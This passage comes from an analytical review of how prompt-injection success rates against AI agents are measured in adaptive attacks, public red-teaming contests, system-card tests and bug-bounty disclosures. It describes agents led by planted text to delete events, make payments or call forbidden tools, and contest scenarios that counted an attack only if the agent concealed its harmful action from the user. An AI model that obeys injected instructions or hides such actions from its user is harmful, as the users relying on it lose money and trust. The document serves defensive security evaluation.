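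The opposing argument is that most real attackers are much weaker than those in these experiments. They may not know how the victim's agent is set up, can't retry freely, and may never learn why an attack failed. *RAISED* limits its claims to fixed attacks for a related reason, arguing that an adaptive attacker has an extra capability and that testing against one answers a different question. Some adaptive tests also assume conditions that favour the attacker. Shi and colleagues, for example, assume that Gemini always reads the hostile content and that nobody limits or monitors the attacker's queries.

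The evidence on these obstacles is mixed. The victim is only a little safer when the attacker doesn't know the defence. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with it. It also isn't much protection if the attacker doesn't know the user's exact task, since NIST's attacks worked on new tasks and Shi and colleagues' messages worked in new conversations.

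Lack of access to the model is a bigger obstacle. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. An automated attacker that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time, and in 30% of cases it succeeded at least once in four independent runs. The argument about retries and feedback is weak for a popular browser agent, because anyone can open an account, but it is stronger for a company's internal agent that outsiders can't query.

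The right attacker depends on the purpose of the test. A bank deciding whether to let an agent make payments without approval needs to know what a determined attacker could do, because one success could be very expensive. It should use the strongest attacker it can get, and even then a low success rate won't prove the agent is safe. Someone forecasting how many customers will lose money next month needs attackers who resemble the criminals those customers will meet, including those who copy old messages and give up quickly.

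The 18% rate for old attacks on Gemini 2.5 was a misleading measure of its robustness, as Shi and colleagues point out. But it could be a reasonable estimate of the success rate for criminals who had attacks of that quality and didn't update them when the new model came out. The 94.6% rate is more relevant to an attacker willing to develop a new message for that calendar scenario.

Forecasting real-world exploitation also requires knowing what share of attacks come from people who adapt. Suppose copied messages never work on an agent, while messages from adaptive attackers work 30% of the time. If 1% of hostile messages come from adaptive attackers, the overall success rate is 0.3%. If 20% do, it is 6%. Neither fixed nor adaptive tests measure that share, and it could rise quickly if one attacker finds a working message and sells it to others.

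### What adaptive attacks cost

The cost of adapting an attack affects how many criminals will do it, but few papers report that cost. Shi and colleagues put the cost of creating a highly successful message against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10. In the earlier break-even example, adding $10 to the $100 cost of planting hidden text would raise the success rate the attacker needs from 1% to only 1.1%.

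Newer models take more work to attack. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that training its attacker took about 90,000 calls to the target models, and would have taken 78 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) if those models had run locally. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $234. The 90,000 calls may be a bigger obstacle for a criminal, since a provider could notice them and close the account. *AutoPI* adds that *Climbing the Hill*, which describes a rival attacker, gives no training cost.

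A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. The filter PIGuard stopped all fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini, but *AutoDojo*'s attack, which uses few queries, succeeded 28% of the time. Nasr and colleagues, with up to 800 tries per case, succeeded 49% to 71% of the time on four other models. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but a reader who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge the filter.

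Even an attack success rate of zero is useful if the paper reports the attacker's resources. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found no successes with an automated attacker that had five tries per case and spent about $10 in total, and it limits its claim to that budget. *AttriGuard* (2026) states that its attacker gets 200 tries per case and knows which defence it faces. A forecaster could match tests like these to attackers with similar resources.

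Computing bills also leave out people's time. The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or $500 each. Most of the 500 participants won nothing, so their work would have cost far more at ordinary wages.

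## Public red-teaming contests

Nasr and colleagues' contest was small compared with those on the security firm Gray Swan's website, the Arena. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 19 contests since September 2024 and more than $1 million in prizes. Contests draw hundreds or thousands of people, who find attacks that a small team would probably miss, but the success rates depend heavily on the rules.

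### How a contest works

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules of a contest held in March and April 2025. Contestants chose a model, listed under a code name, and a goal, such as making a calendar assistant delete all its user's events. They then wrote an attack, saw the agent's response and revised the attack if it failed. Code names keep contestants from favouring or avoiding a model because of its reputation, and Gray Swan could disqualify anyone who tried to identify the models. The rules also banned automated tools and required contestants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest.

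Half of the $171,800 in prizes went to the contestants who succeeded against the most combinations of model and goal. Succeeding twice on the same combination didn't improve a contestant's position, so contestants had reason to try a working attack on the next model. With 22 models and 44 goals, there were at most 968 combinations. The top five contestants each broke 924, Gray Swan (2025) reported, so they were ranked by speed.

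In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), attacks were judged by a program that checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, by a vote of three language models, or by both, depending on the goal. A contestant whose attack was rejected could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute.

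Some contestants fooled the judges instead of the agent. For example, one goal was to make an agent break its rule against writing in French, and a contestant got credit by having it repeat a single French word that looks almost English. Contestants look for the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's, so a judge will probably have a higher false positive rate in a contest than on ordinary responses. Appeals correct only false negatives, because contestants don't appeal when a judge wrongly gives them credit.

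### Direct and indirect attacks

Almost 2,000 people took part in the 2025 challenge. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect attacks had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. But the two kinds of attack had different goals, which may explain some of the gap.

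These rates can't be shares of all attempts, because the paper's average for both kinds of attack is 12.7%, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.5%. Gray Swan divided each model's successes by all the chats with it and got rates from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The paper may have counted only the attacks that contestants sent to the judges. In a later Gray Swan contest, counting this way would have raised the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. If the paper did this, 27.1% is the success rate for attacks that contestants already thought had worked, and the rate for all indirect attempts would be several times lower. Indirect attacks would still look about five times as successful as direct ones, provided contestants were equally selective in submitting both kinds.

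In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou (2025) gave the success rate as 100% and also said that agents broke their rules about once every 25 chats. The 100% is a scenario-level rate, meaning that contestants eventually succeeded against every agent, after an average of more than 1,800 attempts on each combination of model and goal.

### Turning successful attacks into a benchmark

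Zou, Lin and colleagues then built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the successful attacks. They removed doubtful ones with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and goal, leaving 4,700. They ran these on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest.

Models in the benchmark broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the goals after one attack per goal, and most did so on nearly all of the goals after 10 to 100 attacks each. These rates are much higher than in the contest because the benchmark leaves out the 96.5% of contest attempts that failed. They are more relevant to a criminal who copies or buys a proven attack than to a criminal who has to invent a new one.

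### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held later in 2025, produced the data for NIST's finding that all 13 models could be attacked successfully. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

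The scenario-level rates, which exclude four pilot scenarios, were far higher. Contestants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. Some scenarios were therefore probably much harder than others, although contestants also spread their attempts unevenly.

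In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, for an attack on an email-sorting agent to count, the agent had to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply for concealment. In seven scenarios, only the action counted.

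This requirement lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply satisfied the judge in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply did so in 23.7% of the cases where it carried out the action, which implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. If the action alone had counted, the success rate would have been roughly twice as high for Gemini and four times as high for Opus. Gemini's rate would then have been about 8 times Opus's, instead of 17 times.

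Whether an attack should have to be concealed to count as a success depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants a security hole in a program needs the programmer not to notice. A thief who has received an irreversible payment may not care what the agent tells its user afterwards, so the contest's rates are too low for this kind of theft. Even if the agent's reply doesn't mention the attack, the user might discover it in the agent's log of actions, though Dziemian and colleagues think the logs are too long for most people to inspect.

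Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a graphical interface and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents resisted attacks best because their scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, the more artificial scenarios overstate the risk to deployed agents. But the attackers' goals in the coding scenarios may also have been harder to achieve.

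### A steady yield from a few people

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Dziemian (2026) describes this as "no sign of a plateau" in a Gray Swan post, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Contestants kept finding attacks that worked, but they weren't necessarily finding new weaknesses at a steady rate. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted again.

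One contestant's template accounts for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. After 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, successes against several models also came faster for a while, possibly because contestants had found a good method and were reusing it.

The top 50 contestants made about 88% of the attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the other contestants. They also had a similar share of the successes, so they seem to have stood out more for persistence than for a high success rate per attempt.

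The contest's average mostly reflects the results of about 50 very persistent people. A criminal who gives up after 80 attempts would find far fewer working attacks than they did, even with the same success rate per attempt. Gray Swan lists 4,508 red-teamers, of whom only 1,179 have had at least one success.

However, the necessary skills may not be rare. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that an undergraduate without a technical background could probably become fairly competent without years of experience.

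### Which attacks transfer to other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario and reran all 2,679 on every model that could accept them. An attack's success on other models depended on which model it had first worked against.

| Model the attacks first worked against | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
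|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models transfer well because they exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others, and only the strongest work against the most robust model. The contest results are consistent with both explanations. The transfer rates may also be too high, because contestants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for others.

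Someone with an attack that works on the most robust model could probably use it against many products. Finding such an attack takes effort, since a 0.5% success rate means about 200 attempts per success. Someone who practises only on a weak open model will have much less success against the best commercial models.

Attacks can also carry over to different kinds of task. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected 208,095 distinct attacks from a contest in which 839 people attacked an email assistant. The attacks worked 37% of the time on coding tasks and 28% to 45% on file management tasks.

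The reruns ranked the models similarly to the contest, with some changes. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest in the contest, but its 45% in the reruns was lower than Nova 1 Premier's 51% and Qwen3 VL's 53%. A ranking based on contest results may therefore be reliable only when the differences between models are large.

### What contestants knew

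Contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena knew much more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would see their text, and they knew exactly which action to trigger, including the details of the tool call. A real attacker might first have to find out which tools the agent has, or the internal ID of the email they want it to mark as read. Contestants could also revise an attack many times before submitting it, and the agent always read what they wrote.

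The organisers also made the agents less protected than many deployed ones. They asked companies to switch off safeguards such as filters and disabled reasoning in most of the models. Reasoning may help agents resist attacks, since the collected attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their results "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability rather than real-world attack frequencies". They are right that the rates don't measure how often attacks happen. In their post and paper, they also warn that a rate of 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but how serious it is depends on how often the agent encounters attacks.

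A real attack could succeed more often than 0.5% of the time, however, because that rate includes all the contestants' failed drafts. A thief can test drafts on their own account and send victims only the one that works. If 199 drafts failed against Opus 4.5 and the 200th succeeded, the contest would record a rate of 0.5%. Judging by the reruns, the successful draft might work half the time if the thief sent it to other agents in exactly the same situation. Real victims' conversations would differ, so the rate would probably be lower than 50%, but it could still be far above 0.5%. The contest didn't test attacks on conversations that the attacker couldn't see.

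Real attacks could also be easier than attacks in the contest, because some of the contest's limits don't apply to real attackers. Contestants controlled one piece of text, and the agent had one turn to act on it. A real attacker could plant text in several places, or send a second email that builds on the agent's reply to the first. Dziemian and colleagues did not study this kind of multi-turn escalation, but they note that it has worked in other settings. Criminals can also automate their attempts, which the rules of the 2025 challenge did not allow.

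*LLMail-Inject* made attacks harder in ways that are closer to real use. The assistant first had to retrieve the hostile email from a database, so an attack could fail without the model reading it. The email then had to get past defences and trigger a tool call with the correct details. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tested models on the attacks they had collected, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 47% against GPT-5 mini. They still succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. These rates are for collected attacks, so they aren't comparable with the Arena's 0.5% to 8.5%, which includes every failed attempt.

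### How collected attacks go stale

Contest attacks are strongest when they are new. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models and on open models so that the developer can train against them. After that, a collected attack may fail on a new model even though a contestant could quickly write one that works. In the reruns, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may have made the newer model more robust in general, but the attacks were also at a disadvantage because nobody had developed them against it. Dziemian says that Gray Swan plans to hold new contests every quarter to keep the benchmark current.

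Which attacks are kept also affects the results. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 were collected against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus 4.5, so most did not have to succeed against a very robust model. A low average success rate across the collection could therefore hide a model's serious weakness to the few strongest attacks. Conversely, a template that works on many models can enter the collection once for each of them, which gives extra weight to attacks that transfer easily.

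The public sample is even less representative. To avoid putting commercial products at risk, Gray Swan released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Because of this selection, a researcher who ran them on those closed models would expect a success rate close to zero.

Newer contests avoid stale attacks, but their results aren't always comparable with those of older contests. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened an indirect prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week. Fredrikson told Kahn that all models on the public Arena now have guardrails. He also said that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. If success rates are lower than in 2025, the models may have improved, but the added guardrails or a change in who takes part could also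 explain some of the drop.

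## Comparisons of the same models across different tests

Success rates may fall from one contest to the next because the models improved or because the contest changed. Running the same models through several tests helps to separate these explanations. If a rate mostly reflected the model, it would be about the same in every test. A rate that changes a lot between tests is unlikely to hold for criminals, whose attacks differ from any test in who is attacking, what they want and which product they face. Similar rates across tests would be weaker evidence that the rate will hold, because tests can share a flaw. Many, for example, make sure that the agent reads the attack.

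### Four models in four tests

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 has results for four of the company's models. In a week-long live bug bounty run by Gray Swan, expert red-teamers attacked models whose names they didn't know, in 11 scenarios covering coding, computer use (operating a graphical interface) and other tool use. Separate coding and computer-use tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated adaptive attacker, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser test used attacks from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios that Anthropic chose so that the agent always saw the attack.

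The table gives attempt-level rates with thinking on, meaning the model reasons in writing before it acts. Where two figures appear, the first is without safeguards and the second is with them.

| Model | Bug bounty (no safeguards) | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not tested | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
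| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 12.71% / 2.99% | 12.0% / 6.21% | 50.7% / 1.16% |

Mythos 5 missed the bounty because Anthropic had withdrawn it after a US export control directive.

Without safeguards, the order of the models is mostly stable across tests. Sonnet 4.6 was the most vulnerable in all four tests, and Opus 4.8 was second in the three tests that included all four models. The only change was in the computer-use test, where Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 swapped places. This may be due to chance, since Shade succeeded in four of the 14 scenarios against each.

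The same model's attack success rate can vary widely between tests. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.19% of the time in the bounty and 31.5% of the time in the browser test, a difference of more than 160 times. With safeguards on, the browser rate was 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. It would therefore be accurate to say that attacks on Opus 4.8 work almost one time in three or almost never, depending on the test and whether safeguards were on.

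The size of the gap between two models also differs from test to test. Attacks succeeded equally often against Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 in the bounty, but about 3 times as often against Opus 4.8 in the computer-use test, 23 times as often in the coding test and 34 times as often in the browser test. Someone deciding whether to pay to upgrade from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 could tell from three of the tests that Sonnet 5 is safer, but not by how much.

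### Reasons for the different levels

The bounty used human attackers, while the coding and computer-use tests used automated ones. The scenarios and number of attempts also differed, so nobody can say how much each difference affected the results.

Shade's attack success rates are still higher than the bounty's when the tests cover the same kind of work. In Anthropic's breakdown of the bounty results by type of task, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding and 0.07% in computer use. Shade's rates were 17 times higher in coding and about 100 times higher in computer use.

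Some of this difference comes from how the tests count attacks. Each red-teamer in the bounty could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, so repeating a working attack couldn't add to the successes. The bounty's denominator also includes all the failed attempts. Shade could keep using an attack that worked. In the browser test, professionals had already found good attacks before the counting started. The bounty rate is therefore closer to an attacker's chance of success with an untested idea, and the browser rate is closer to the chance with a finished attack.

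Gray Swan also prepared the attacker differently for each test. It trained the coding version of Shade on an earlier set of models, which included Sonnet 4.6, and then used it on the newer ones. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 4.6's attack success rate in the coding test is therefore too high to compare directly with the other models' rates. For the computer-use test, Gray Swan optimised the attacker directly on the test cases.

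The same setting can raise the attack success rate in one test and lower it in another. Turning thinking off raised Opus 4.8's rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in the coding test but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser test. A developer with only the coding results would leave thinking on to protect a browser agent, which might make it more vulnerable.

### Successes concentrated in some scenarios

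The average also depends on which scenarios the tester included. In the browser test, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, all of them in 81 of the 129 scenarios. About half of the attempts in those 81 scenarios succeeded, and none did in the other 48. If every attempt had the same 31.5% chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in 98% of scenarios, rather than the 63% observed.

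Other results follow a similar pattern. If attempts had succeeded independently at the same rates, 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios would have broken practically all of them against Opus 4.8, but only 23 were broken. For Mythos 5 in the browser test, the formula gives 97%, but the result was 55%. Sonnet 5 is an exception. The formula gives 9% for the browser test and the result was 7%, so the few successful attacks against it were spread thinly across scenarios.

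A different choice of scenarios could have produced a very different rate for Opus 4.8. With only the 81 vulnerable scenarios, the rate would have been about 50%, and with only the other 48 it would have been zero. The average across all 129 would predict how often real attacks succeed only if criminals chose vulnerable and resistant situations in the same proportions as the test does.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports the extreme case. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of its 2,800 computer-use attempts against Opus 5, with all of the successes in a single scenario. Without that scenario, the attack success rate would have been zero.

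### What safeguards change

Safeguards reduced the attempt-level attack success rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 400 in the browser test, 3.4 in the coding test and 1.4 in the computer-use test. They moved browsing from the model's weakest area to its strongest, so using the rates without safeguards to predict which Anthropic product was most at risk would give the wrong answer.

The browser agent probably gained more because it had more protection. In the July card, Anthropic describes two layers of browser safeguards: prompt injection probes that flag text in tool results that looks like a planted instruction, and a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The coding and computer-use tests used only the probes.

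The July card also shows that Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which always has the probes on, so the unprotected rate describes a product that Anthropic doesn't offer. That rate could still be relevant to another company that builds a browser agent on the same model without adding safeguards.

Safeguards help less against an attacker who can keep trying. In the coding test with thinking turned off, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 from 45.26% to 8.70%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The safeguards removed about four-fifths of the risk from an attacker who sends each victim one message, but almost none of the risk from one who can make 200 attempts against a single company.

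Press coverage can fail to distinguish a model from its safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero, which was measured with both layers of safeguards on. Without them, attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts and in 11 scenarios. This is a large improvement on Opus 4.8, but it does not show that the model alone has solved browser-based prompt injection.

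### A stronger attacker changes the order

So far the order of the models has held up better than the levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, weakens that conclusion. Gray Swan had built a stronger version of Shade, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. These are the attempt-level rates with thinking on:

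| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 fell from second best to worst, although the scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same. Sonnet 5 still ranked first without the probes, but Fable 5.1 overtook it when they were used. The probes cut the attack success rate by four-fifths for Opus 5 but only a fifth for Sonnet 5, so the models' ranking without probes is a poor predictor of their ranking with them.

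Success rates vary even more between tests. In the same card, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time in computer use and 90.93% of the time in coding, about 500 times as often. Anthropic believes that the stronger attacker reflects a "highly permissive threat model" and not what real attackers can do, because Gray Swan optimised it on the scenarios it was tested on. This is a fair objection to using 90.93% as a forecast, but the earlier attacker was also optimised on its test scenarios, and its low success rates looked reassuring two months before.

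### When a safeguard makes attacks easier

Fallbacks to an older model also complicate the rates for the Fable models. Anthropic's products have classifiers that look for dangerous requests, such as those for help with hacking. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, the software can pass it to Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic first included these fallbacks in its prompt injection tests in September.

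With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the coding requests meant for Fable 5.1 and 99% of those meant for Fable 5, so the attack success rates reported for the two Fable models mostly measure Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered against the stronger attacker. These may have been the easier cases, though, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most suspicious.

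The fallbacks probably also explain why the earlier attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. For Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, the rate was nearly the same in both months.

A safeguard against hacking requests made prompt injection easier by passing hostile text to a weaker model. Anyone who tested Opus 5 alone in July would therefore have underestimated how often the same attacks work when fallbacks are on. This is the reverse of the error testers tend to expect, since laboratory tests usually leave safeguards out and are assumed to overstate the real product's attack success rate. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

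Fallbacks did not cause similar harm on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, which uses attacks collected from public contests. Only one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled for Fable 5.1 (0.06%). Under the stronger Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and every successful attack was on one of these, so attacks must have worked on roughly 89% of the requests it handled. The two tests used different scenarios, but the success rates still differed greatly for one model in the same role.

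The September card also corrects an error in the earlier runs labelled "without thinking" for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Gray Swan found that thinking had been left on in these runs because the default setting had changed. Sonnet 5's corrected computer-use rate without thinking is 4.86%, compared with 6.04% in the June card. The change is small beside the other differences, but the wrong label could have led even careful readers to draw conclusions about the effect of thinking from runs in which it was never turned off.

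### The same message in two places

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* varies only where the attack appears, while the comparisons so far vary several things at once. It tests 13 models in AgentDojo's four settings, and in each case the attacker controls one tool. The hostile message appears either in the text that the tool returns or in the tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. The message, the user's task, the attacker's goal and the check for success are the same in both places.

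On average the two places were about equally dangerous, with success rates of 37.5% for tool outputs and 31.5% for descriptions. Individual models differed enormously:

| Model | Message in the tool's output | Message in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

The 13 models form 78 pairs. In 35 of these pairs (44.9%), the model that was safer against attacks in tool outputs was more vulnerable to attacks in descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would reverse, so the ranking for tool outputs predicted the ranking for descriptions only slightly better than chance.

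This looks very different from the stable order in Anthropic's June results. One likely reason is that Anthropic's four models share a developer that works on prompt injection across all its products, so a newer model may improve everywhere at once. The 13 models come from six families, and their developers may have trained them against different attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, resisted every message placed in a tool's output, where most benchmarks put their attacks. Its developer may have trained it on such attacks, though the experiment can't show this.

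The error in the absolute rates was less widespread. Testing only tool outputs understated the higher of a model's two attack success rates by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4 points. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the average falls to 2.1 points.

The researchers also tried to predict which of two surfaces, outputs or descriptions, each model was more vulnerable through, using its results in three of the settings to predict the fourth. The prediction was right in 76.9% of the 52 cases (95% confidence interval 59.6% to 92.3%). Always guessing "outputs" would have been right in at least 31 cases, or 60%. The method failed for model families it had no data on. A tester with a new model would do better to try a few attacks on both surfaces. Five pairs of trial attacks recovered about 73% of the benefit of knowing the weaker surface in advance.

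The effect of defences also depended on where the attack was placed. Across three models in the banking setting, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text reduced the success rate of attacks in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks in tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld some tools' specifications from the agent stopped both kinds of attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

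How much this matters in practice depends on where attackers can insert text. Anyone can write a web page or an email that a tool will return, but an attacker who wants to change a tool's description usually has to control the tool and get someone to install it. A ranking based on attacks through tool outputs could still be useful for agents whose owners use only trusted tools.

The experiment used essentially one hostile message with different goals filled in, so another message might produce other reversals. The researchers repeated it with four models outside AgentDojo. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 had the same weaker surface as before, but Llama 3.3 70B switched from being more vulnerable through outputs in AgentDojo to being more vulnerable through descriptions in the smaller test. This is weak evidence, with only four scenarios and 40 runs per model on each surface, but it suggests that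 a model's weaker surface can also change between tests.

### Comparing companies

Gray Swan's benchmark allows some comparison between companies, because it runs the same collected attacks on all of them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, helped to build it. These are the July rates for at least one success in 15 attempts, as Anthropic reported them:

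| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The gap between companies in the benchmark also appeared in the bounty, where attacks succeeded 3.08% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 0.19% against Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. If anything, the comparison favours the other companies' models, because Gray Swan tested them as the public uses them, possibly with safeguards, but tested the Claude models without their safeguards. This is fairly good evidence that the Claude models were harder to attack in these ways.

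The benchmark and the browser test rank the Claude models differently. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5, the model had the best result to date on a Gray Swan benchmark, and in July it was still ahead of Sonnet 5. But in the browser test without protections, attacks succeeded 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and tool use, so one explanation is that Mythos 5 had a weakness specific to browsers.

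Other companies' own figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI reported an average of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 3.1% that Gray Swan measured for a single attempt. This is the closest match here between a developer's figure and an outside one, but the two averages cover different attacks and could agree by chance. Google's team of attacking agents broke at least 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash within 320 tries. On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts and was the most resistant model from outside Anthropic. NIST's published rates are for an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is too old to compare with any of these models.

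Most of these figures come from developers testing their own models. Anthropic gives unusually full detail and published the 90.93% result for a model it had just released, but it still chooses which tests to report. Gray Swan runs the benchmark and the bounty, but also works with the developers it ranks.

The tests also change from one card to the next, so rates from different cards aren't directly comparable. Between July and September, Anthropic went from 129 browser scenarios to 110, and Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37. On that benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. New attacks and the fallbacks could both have contributed, and neither would mean that Opus 5 itself had become weaker. The card for Anthropic's November model, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), again has a section on prompt injection.

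## Vulnerabilities disclosed in shipped agents and bug bounty reports

Every success rate cited so far comes from a test that covers only the situations its designer thought of. Security researchers who attack shipped products look for any flaw, including flaws in the software around the model. Their findings show what the tests leave out, but not how often an attack works or how often criminals use it.

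### How a flaw becomes public

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the company that makes the product. The company tries to reproduce the attack, decides whether it counts as a vulnerability and works on a fix. The researcher then publishes the details. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that Google pays only researchers who give it time to fix the problem before they publish, but doesn't ask them to keep quiet after that.

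The company may also publish a numbered entry in the CVE catalogue. The entry for EchoLeak, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, has one sentence about the flaw, the product's name, a general category of weakness, a severity score and a link to Microsoft's advisory. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Three days after publication, CISA added that it knew of no exploitation, that attackers could automate the attack and that the technical impact was total. The entry doesn't record how often the attack worked, how many attempts the researchers made or how many customers were exposed.

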